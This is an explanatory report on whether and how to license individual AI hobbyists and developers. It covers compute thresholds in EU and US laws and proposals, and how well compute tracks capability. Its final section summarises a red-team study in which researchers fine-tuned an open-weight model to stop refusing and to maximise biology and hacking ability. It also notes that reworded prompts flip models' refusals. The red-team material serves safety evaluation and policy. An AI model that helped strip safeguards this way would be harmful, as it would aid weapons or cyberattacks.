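The effect of a license therefore depends on how much of the harm is accidental. Suppose a scheme prevents 16 percent of accidents, roughly what graduated driver licensing seems to achieve at age 16, and does nothing about deliberate harm. If 90 of every 100 harmful incidents are accidents, the scheme prevents about 14 incidents, but if only 10 are accidents, it prevents fewer than 2. Damage would fall by an even smaller share if deliberate incidents tended to be worse than accidents.

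For AI, a test might help developers who would otherwise weaken a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it, but it would do little to stop those who remove safeguards on purpose. A license could hinder deliberate misusers only if someone who controls something they need asks to see it, as a rocket motor dealer does. Even then, they would be hindered by the license check and whatever the licensing authority knew about them, and the exam would add very little.

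## What tiers do AI laws and proposals set, and where do individuals fall?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. These laws set tiers mainly by training compute and sometimes by revenue, and nearly every hobbyist falls below the lowest tier. None of them requires an individual to pass a test or hold a license before training, fine-tuning or publishing a model.

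Suppose a good home graphics card does 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In a year of nonstop use, it would do about 3 × 10²¹ operations. The table shows how long that card would need to reach the main compute thresholds in current laws and proposals.

| Training compute | Where the line appears | What happens above it | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Draft treaty from MIRI, a research group | Government monitoring | 3 years |
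| 10²³ FLOP | European Union | Documentation duties | 32 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's draft treaty | Ban | 320 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | European Union | Risk assessment, incident reports | 3,200 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California, New York, a bill in Congress | Safety disclosures | 32,000 years |

Renting helps, at a price. A hundred such cards could reach 10²³ in about four months.

### The European Union

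The EU's AI Act has the lowest thresholds of any law in the table. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Its maker must document how it works, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk." Its maker must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the Commission can also put a smaller model in this top tier because of its capabilities. Neither tier requires approval before release, so the scheme is closer to registration than to licensing.

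For someone who modifies another developer's model, the guidelines have a one-third rule. The modifier takes on a maker's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Take a model with 8 billion weights that its maker trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the original run took about

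6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP,

and the line for modifiers is 2.4 × 10²³. A hobbyist who fine-tunes all the weights on 10 million tokens, roughly the text of 75 novels, uses about 4.8 × 10¹⁷. That is one 500,000th of the line. Merging and quantization could hardly ever cross it.

Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute use a threshold of a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, which would still take one graphics card about ten years. Anyone who exceeds their threshold has to document only the modification.

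The Act also exempts makers of open models from much of the paperwork. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, and let anyone use, change and share the model for free. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and they lose the exemption if the model reaches the systemic-risk tier.

Many hobbyists may fall outside the Act. It doesn't cover work on a model before it goes on the market, so people can train privately without these duties. Supplying a model to the market must also be part of a commercial activity, though the model can be free. But the guidelines list uploading to a public repository as one way to put a model on the market, which leaves some doubt about whether the Act covers a hobbyist who publishes a very large model with no business purpose.

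### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Their developers must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

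California's legislators shifted the bill's focus away from smaller developers as they revised it. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and excluded models below the compute threshold, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that California and New York apply the revenue test only to "large" frontier developers. An individual who trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have the lighter set of duties even with no revenue. A federal draft would have exempted that person because it covered only developers with revenue above $50 million.

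### Does any country license individual developers?

China probably comes closest to a licensing system. *The AI Driver's Licence* lists algorithm registration and data security assessments among China's requirements. Companies must complete these steps before offering many generative AI services to the public, and in practice regulators can hold a service back. The rules apply to the service, not to research that a developer keeps private. An individual who launched a public chatbot might have to go through the process, but one who fine-tuned a model at home would not.

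No country is known to require a personal license to train or publish an AI model. Nobody seems to have surveyed every country's law, so there could be an exception.

American agencies probably couldn't create a full licensing system without new legislation. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo from LawAI, concludes that licensing even frontier models would almost certainly require it. The memo reviews many older statutes, including the Korean War-era Defense Production Act, and finds that they could be used for only parts of such a system.

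### An export license for one company

In a letter dated June 12, 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on a single company, the leading AI developer Anthropic. The company would need an export license before giving any foreign person access to its new Mythos and Fable models, even one of its own employees in the United States.

Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Two weeks later a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. It did not mention exemptions for Fable 5.

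The government acted after another company, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials thought this could give users a working cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the letter as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

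The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown notes that the department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the letter exceeded the government's powers.

The Commerce Department could send the same kind of letter to an individual. According to LawAI, the department can tell a person or a company that a particular act needs a license, and showing controlled software to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. In theory, a hobbyist who privately sent altered weights to a friend abroad could receive such a letter.

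Export rules generally don't cover software that someone has published without restrictions. A hobbyist might therefore take less legal risk by posting a model publicly than by sending it to one foreign friend, although posting it spreads any danger much further. But in its June letter, the department interpreted the export rules more broadly than it had before, so this protection may be less secure than it looks.

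In August the White House presented technology companies with a framework for reviewing the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. The review is voluntary and would not apply to open-weight models, according to three unnamed people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The White House had not yet published the framework. Nearly all hobbyists start from open weights, so the exemption would cover them. It may not last if it is based on open models being less capable than the best closed ones.

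### Three bills in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) grades developers by compute and then by dollar amounts over the previous 36 months.

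| Developer | Training compute | Revenue | AI spending | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | No minimum | No minimum | None of the duties below |
| Large frontier | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Public risk framework, yearly outside audit |
| Very large frontier | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed organization |

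Rep. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said the bill was aimed at a "handful of companies" and not at startups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would license only the organizations that assess very large developers, so individual developers would not need a license. An assessor could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough.

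The July text could still cause some confusion about fine-tuning because it adds the compute from the original training run to the compute from any later fine-tuning. California's law has nearly the same wording. If a hobbyist fine-tunes an open-weight model that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the result might count as a frontier model, however little fine-tuning the hobbyist did. The hobbyist probably wouldn't count as a frontier developer, though, because that means an entity that trained a model using that much compute, which most naturally refers to the entity's own compute. Even if the hobbyist did count, the framework and audit duties wouldn't apply, because they start at $1 billion in spending.

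Under the July text, the regulator could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to change the law if much smaller models became dangerous. The European Commission, by contrast, can already designate a smaller model.

Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would come closest to a true licensing law. Hashim and colleagues describe it as requiring approval before a developer can release an advanced model, and say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The approval would apply to the model, so it would resemble the check a radio design must pass before sale more than an operator's license. The effect on people who fine-tune models would depend largely on whether an altered copy of an approved model needed its own approval.

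The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the government could limit how fast a company's AI improves. Most of this would take effect after 18 months. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

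That liability rule could matter to an individual if the law treated someone who fine-tunes a model as its developer. A draft statute by policy analyst Dean Ball would treat anyone who fine-tunes a model, or otherwise substantially changes its weights, as the developer of the new version. This would help settle who is responsible for a model derived from a long series of earlier ones, but it would also give hobbyists all of a developer's duties unless a threshold exempted them.

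These bills would probably affect hobbyists mainly through the supply of base models. The July FRONTIER text gives releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that can call for a new risk assessment. Under any of the three bills, the government could stop a release it considered too dangerous. If companies published fewer strong models as a result, hobbyists would have fewer to build on, even though none of the new duties applied to them.

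### Proposals that reach smaller developers

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed federal licensing with a deliberately broad definition of frontier AI. It reasoned that nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. Developers of clearly harmless models that fell within the definition could use a fast-track exemption. The group later planned to add lower tiers, where developers would have to report what they were doing but wouldn't need a license.

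The group meant to leave existing open models alone, and its staff did not expect the plan to affect most developers outside the big companies, except those building on those companies' models. That exception could include many hobbyists if the companies released the weights. A fast track also works only while few people need it, as the FCC learned in the 1970s when it received a flood of applications for CB radio licenses.

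The lowest compute thresholds come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Its 2025 draft international agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model, and have governments monitor training runs of 10²² FLOP or more.

The draft agreement would also require owners to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (data-center chips that sell for tens of thousands of dollars each) and keep it in a monitored facility. Someone with one or two graphics cards at home would fall well below this threshold, but a startup or a rich club with a small cluster might not. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, which could affect even individuals without powerful hardware.

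*The AI Driver's Licence* proposes licensing users of systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. An international body would set the requirements, independent organizations would issue the licenses, and governments would audit them. Applicants would show identification, study online for about 5 to 12 hours and pass a test. The license would be cheap and permanent, unless new models created risks that required more training.

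Under the proposal, companies offering advanced AI would have to check that each user had a license, much as rocket motor dealers ask for a certificate. But someone who runs an open-weight model at home is both the provider and the user, so nobody else would check for a license. The proposal would work best for models people use through a company's website, where the company can already refuse them service.

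### The argument over licensing

In 2023 OpenAI called for licensing powerful models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how governments have since turned toward making companies publish safety frameworks. The MONITOR Act would return to the idea of licensing and revive some of the older objections to it.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, argues in his Brookings essay that a license is first of all an act of exclusion. The FCC originally licensed broadcasters partly to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. The industry gradually got those expectations weakened, and the licenses came to protect their holders. Wheeler expects AI licenses to enrich large companies in the same way.

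Wheeler also expects "pirate AI." During his time at the FCC, the agency shut down an unlicensed radio station that consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He thinks open-weight models make unlicensed AI about as easy to set up.

His first objection is much weaker for hobbyists. A city has room for only so many television stations, so each license is valuable and shuts others out. But anyone who passes the test can get an amateur radio license, and holding one gives nobody a monopoly. A similar license for AI hobbyists would create little market power, though the test could still put people off.

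Wheeler would prefer a new federal agency to set standards for what AI products do, whoever makes them. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC limits on radio emissions, though the FCC did not tell the manufacturer how to design it. This approach suits mass-produced products. An agency could hardly test every new model on Hugging Face before release, so for hobbyists the standards would mostly matter after something had gone wrong.

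Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think licensing would fail even against larger developers. Malicious developers could ignore it, so the government would need to monitor data centers. As training got cheaper, it would have to monitor more computers and secure more international cooperation. They estimate that training Falcon, a leading open model when they wrote, took 384 chips 60 days and cost less than $1 million, which a rich individual could have paid. At a typical working speed for those chips, the training used about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the EU's lower threshold.

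They conclude that licensing would gain a few years at most. In image recognition, one of their examples, the cost of training a model to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. At that pace, a $100 million training run would take about 17 years to fall to $10,000, though costs seem to have fallen faster for language models. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) raises a related concern that more efficient training could make legal compute thresholds obsolete.

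Supporters of licensing fairly reply that a few years could be valuable if people used them to prepare. *The AI Driver's Licence* adds that a safeguard can be worth having even if it often fails, as long as others catch some of what it misses. Licensing can also let an authority act without proving harm, as the FCC did with the unlicensed man near Los Angeles, though the authority has to find the offender first.

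Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that licensing would concentrate power. If thousands of apps depend on one company's model, a single flaw in it exposes them all. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, an applicant rejected by one can be rejected by many. They see large companies' lobbying for licenses as an attempt to capture their regulators. A graded license for hobbyists would raise this concern mainly if the tests were expensive or if established companies wrote them.

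Recent evidence on regulatory capture is mixed. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought the company's business interests had won out. In contrast, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, warned that the draft's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would eventually cover much smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

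A newer argument for licensing, based on the June export letter, is that governments may stop models anyway. Rozenshtein argues that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should give it clear standards and a defined process. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found too dangerous, with protection against political favoritism. Frontier companies may now have to choose between licensing with and without rules. Hobbyists don't face that choice yet, since the government has shown little interest in stopping them.

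## Can training compute grade AI models as power and impulse grade radios and rockets?

Training compute is the closest AI equivalent to a transmitter's power in watts or a rocket motor's impulse in newton-seconds. Developers can estimate it before they start, and models trained with more of it are usually more capable. But the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, and a hobbyist who fine-tunes someone else's model adds very little compute.

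### Estimating the compute

For many language models, the standard estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. To process one token, the program multiplies by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Working backward to find how each weight should change takes about four more.

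Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes the 8-billion-weight model from the earlier example on 100 million tokens instead of 10 million. The estimate is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

which is about 20,000 times below 10²³, the EU's line for general-purpose models. A home graphics card doing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in about 13 hours. Training an adapter would cut the arithmetic by roughly a third, but its main benefit is to save memory. Adjusting all 8 billion weights by the usual methods takes more than 100 gigabytes, and the best gaming card has 32.

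At the same speed of 10¹⁴ operations a second, the card would need about 32 years to reach 10²³ FLOP. That speed is realistic for current hardware. It is a little under half the peak of 209.5 trillion operations a second that NVIDIA lists for its RTX 5090 in 16-bit arithmetic, which developers commonly use for training. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* still called the RTX 5090 the company's fastest card in September 2026. The cheaper RTX 5080 is about half as fast and would need nearly 60 years.

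If hobbyists could train well at 4 bits, the 32 years would shrink to about four without any new hardware. The RTX 5090 can do eight times as many operations a second on 4-bit numbers, and the European Commission (2025) counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

The Commission accepts compute estimates accurate to within 30 percent. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, argue that developers can usually tell whether they are above or below a compute threshold, because training runs differ by factors of ten or more. This is certainly true of the hobbyist above, so in this respect compute works as well as the letter on a rocket motor.

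But compute is a different measure from size. The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP after looking at eight models with roughly a billion weights each. One with 3.8 billion weights fell below the line, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, while one with only 600 million exceeded it, at 1.3 × 10²³. By the formula, the smaller model must have been trained on about 36 trillion tokens, eleven times as many as the larger one. The choice of line was also partly discretionary, as the Commission had proposed 10²² earlier the same year, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of drafts by the law firm Orrick.

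### Why the scale drifts

A 1,500-watt signal heats body tissue as much as it did in 1976, and 600 newton-seconds still give a rocket the same push. Amateurs have learned to communicate farther with less power, and digital modes such as FT8 let them reach other continents on a few watts. But the heating and interference that power limits are meant to control still depend on the wattage.

No law of physics ties a model's abilities to the number of operations used to train it. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute, and estimates of how quickly they do so vary enormously:

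- A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, covering models from 2012 to 2023, found that the compute needed for a given ability fell about threefold each year.
- The research group Epoch AI gets about sixfold from an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability.
- A newsletter essay, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold.
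- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the least compute that any model had needed to reach each level of ability, and how fast that minimum fell from 2023 to 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to some levels was about 60-fold.
- *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares old and new model designs in small experiments. Extended to large training runs, its results work out to about 2.2-fold a year.

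The table gives the time, at each rate, until a home card running nonstop for a year could train a model as capable as one that takes 10²³ FLOP to train now.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until one card could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2-fold | 4.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 3.1 years |
| Epoch AI's index | 6-fold | 1.9 years |
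| Epoch AI's newsletter | 10-fold | 1.5 years |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.2 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 0.8 years |

These times are probably too short for someone training from scratch at home, because the small experiments suggest that the gains from better methods depend heavily on scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, better methods may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20 over a decade, less than hardware improved over the same period. If so, data centers gain much more from new methods than hobbyists do. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the estimate for large runs extrapolates across five orders of magnitude.

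Epoch AI attributes much of the progress to better training data, including text generated by other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher." DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities and needed only 3 percent of the compute. The European Commission requires developers checking a model against the EU's top threshold to count the compute a teacher uses to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. A distilled model can therefore be far more capable than you would expect from its official compute total.

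People can also improve a model's results by spending more compute when they use it. Suppose a model solves a certain programming problem on 5 percent of attempts, and a program can check whether an answer works. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent,

with no extra training. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate way around training thresholds. It adds that a threshold on compute at the time of use would erode too, as models become more efficient. Training compute still matters here, since Weil and colleagues note that, of two models given the same compute to answer a question, the one with more training tends to do better.

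Specialized models are another exception. A model trained on genetic sequences could help someone design a virus even if it used far less compute than a leading chatbot. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, accounted for this by setting a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations but a threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. By contrast, a rocket motor rated at 600 newton-seconds delivers the same impulse whatever the rocket carries, although the cargo can matter too.

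### How soon frontier abilities reach a home computer

Hobbyists don't have to train a capable model, because they can download one. Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single RTX 5090 gaming card performed as well as the best models overall had 6 to 12 months earlier. OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent on a set of very hard science questions in December 2024, and by July 2025 an LG model small enough for one gaming card scored 74 percent.

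Those data end in August 2025, but the models that home machines can run have kept improving. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that could run on Apple's most expensive laptop. Between May 2024 and May 2026, its score on one combined index rose from 10 to 47, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes.

The real gap is probably somewhat longer than the scores imply, because developers of small models often tune them for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* found open models 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Even a lag of a year or two would be short compared with the ten-year term of an amateur radio license.

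*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A milder version of this problem already exists with hobbyists who download and modify models, because companies have already done the compute-intensive training in data centers.

### The EU's trouble with a 2023 threshold

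The EU set its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, when very few models had reached it. By July 2025 the threshold already looked out of date, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare their own companies the extra work. Experts including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a way for developers to show that their model didn't belong in the top tier.

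The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. In February 2026, its priorities for the year included reviewing it, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, the Commission hadn't committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. The Commission was due to gain the power to fine their makers that August.

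It is unclear whether a training-compute threshold should rise or fall over time. As companies build larger data centers, more models cross it, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a growing number of models or keep raising the threshold. But more efficient training makes models below the threshold more capable, which is a reason to lower it. Weil and colleagues point out that a fixed threshold can cover large models that have proved harmless while missing small ones that are dangerous.

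Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the tier's purpose. The AI Act's top tier is partly meant for models that match "the most advanced" ones, as Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* explains, so a rising threshold suits it. A scheme for hobbyists would presumably target particular harms, such as helping someone make a pathogen, which would require a falling threshold. The danger from a given model remains when companies build better ones, although those may help people defend against it.

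It might have to fall a very long way. Suppose an authority wanted its threshold to keep marking the ability that 10²³ FLOP buys today, and the compute needed fell threefold a year. By the end of a ten-year license, the threshold would be

10²³ / 3¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

That is less than the 13-hour fine-tuning job above. Progress may well slow before then, but even a few such changes would take privileges away from people who already had them. General-class radio amateurs lost privileges once, in the 1960s, and resented it.

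### What a modifier inherits

The hobbyist's fine-tuning adds one 150,000th of the compute used to train the 8-billion-weight base model. This is an extreme case, but fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

The same 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP could train a model with 200 million weights from scratch on 4 billion tokens. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per weight, so a model with P weights takes about 6 × P × 20P, or 120P², FLOP to train. Such a model could write passable sentences but would get most questions wrong. The fine-tuned model keeps nearly everything its base model learned from 15 trillion tokens, including how to program and a good deal of chemistry. A license based on the compute each developer used would put both developers in the same tier.

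The compute added by fine-tuning depends on both the model's size and the amount of data, so the total doesn't reveal which model a hobbyist started with. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model takes almost nine times as much compute as fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight one on the same data, but the smaller model would need about as much if the hobbyist used nine times as much data. The total also doesn't show whether the hobbyist taught the model to write recipes or to stop refusing dangerous requests.

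Counting the base model's compute as well would track ability much better, but it would put everyone who modified a large model in a high tier, including someone who had only quantized it for a smaller machine. Merged models raise another problem. The European Commission counts the compute behind all the weights in a merge toward its top threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Two models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore produce one above the threshold, even though averaging their weights takes almost no compute. Models that merge well often share a base, so adding their totals could count the same training twice.

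Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, raise a similar problem about money. If one developer spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that cost another developer $40 million, how much did the first spend on building it? They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and so benefits from lighter rules, but the problem is real. A rocket has one motor, and a range officer can read the motor's class from the letter on its side. For a modified model, the authority would have to choose between a number that leaves out the original training and one that leaves out the modifier's work.

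### Other ways to draw the tiers

People need to be able to look up which license tier applies before they act. Radio amateurs know their frequency before they transmit, and rocket fliers know their motor before they buy it. The main alternatives to compute differ a good deal in how well they allow this.

**Benchmark scores** measure what a model can do, which is closer to what matters. Hobbyists could guess their tier fairly well from the base model's published scores, since light fine-tuning usually doesn't change general ability much. The guess would be less reliable if the base model was close to a tier boundary. They would know the exact score only after training, which is the step that required the license.

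Scores for safe behavior are less dependable. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which slight changes to the wording or format of a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time, so a model could pass one version of a test and fail the next. The paper proposes aviation's approach, in which an authority sets an acceptable failure rate and the maker shows statistically that the product meets it. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 by simple random testing, a developer would need about 30,000 prompts in a row without a failure, which a home computer could manage. But the method covers random errors, and people who want harmful answers don't choose their prompts at random.

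**Dangerous-capability tests** directly assess whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or growing a pathogen. They are probably the best measure of danger discussed here. Weil and colleagues favor testing only models whose training compute exceeds a threshold. This makes sense for companies with large training budgets, but nearly all hobbyists' own training runs would fall below the threshold, so their models would not be tested.

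Hobbyists would also struggle to run such tests themselves. It takes an expert to judge whether laboratory instructions would work, and the questions and answers can be hazardous to publish. Amateur radio examiners can publish their whole question pool because nobody can do much harm with it. An authority could instead test the popular base models and publish a tier for each, much as the rocketry clubs test motors and list the approved ones. Anyone could check a model's tier before downloading it. However, the tier wouldn't cover any capabilities they might add by fine-tuning, and someone would have to keep testing new releases.

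**Cost** is easy to understand but hard to define, because it depends on whether hardware is included. For a hobbyist who already owns the card, the 13-hour job would use about 8 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs less than $2 at typical American prices. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) reports that the cheapest cards in the United States had passed $5,000, up from a launch price of $1,999. *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?* (Lilly, 2026) attributes the shortage to strong demand and competition from AI data centers. A cost threshold that included hardware would have moved people up a tier because of the shortage, even if they were building the same models as before.

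The final training step can also cost very little compared with the research behind it. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run for one distilled model from the Chinese company DeepSeek cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind it cost closer to $1 billion. Costs change over time too, much as compute does. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark performance with leading models has fallen five- to tenfold a year.

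**Revenue**, which Appenzeller and Perault prefer, is the clearest measure, since hobbyists know they earn little or nothing. It is therefore a good way to exempt individuals from rules written for companies, but it is useless for grading them, because nearly all of them would be in the bottom tier whatever models they built.

**Domain**, meaning the subject a model is for, resembles the frequency bands in amateur radio. People who train a model on virus genomes know beforehand that they will do so, and can reasonably be asked to learn something about biological safety. The EU already uses domain to exempt some models. Those above 10²³ FLOP fall outside its general-purpose rules if they can do only a narrow job such as transcription or weather forecasting, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A scheme meant to address biological risks would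 need to treat some narrow models more strictly than general ones. Domain works less well for chatbots because they are trained on nearly every subject, and one that a hobbyist fine-tunes to write detective stories still has whatever it learned about poisons.

**The number of users** is the only measure that developers can't know before release. Most uploaded models attract few downloads, and a developer can't easily predict which will become popular. A site could still tell developers to register once a model passed 10,000 downloads, and give them a month to do it. This would suit harms that grow with the audience, such as bad medical advice, but it would do little about a model that helps make a weapon, because one user would be enough to cause harm.

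## What can one person's fine-tuning do to a model?

Rocket clubs ask more of people who fly bigger motors because those rockets can land harder, but harm from fine-tuning doesn't rise with effort in the same way. OpenAI imitated an attacker with a million-dollar computing budget and made a model only somewhat more dangerous. Yet people have done serious harm with training jobs that take minutes on a home computer.

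Fine-tuning can add abilities to a model, weaken its safeguards or accidentally change its behavior. A license would have to treat each effect differently because they differ in cost and in who is likely to cause them.

### Adding dangerous abilities

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, the company's researchers tried to find out how dangerous an outsider could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they fine-tuned the larger of the model's two versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in breaking into computers.

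The study assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. Very few hobbyists have those resources, so the results are closer to the most an individual could do than to what a typical individual could do.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to solve problems using a web browser and not to refuse requests. They then compared it with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. A model at that level could give a novice real help in making a known biological threat.

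| Test | What it covers | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Experiments that went wrong, using unpublished procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |

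SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on these tests and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of gpt-oss's gains in biology after fine-tuning to the browser and to the model no longer refusing to answer. The released version scored zero on the Gryphon test because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of about 20 percent. The fine-tuned model remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill.

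Fine-tuning added even less in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles, then tested it on harder ones written for professionals. Its score rose by less than the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, o3 and every version of the model scored zero unless they received hints.

The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

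Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained it heavily on long tasks, so narrow extra training had little left to improve.

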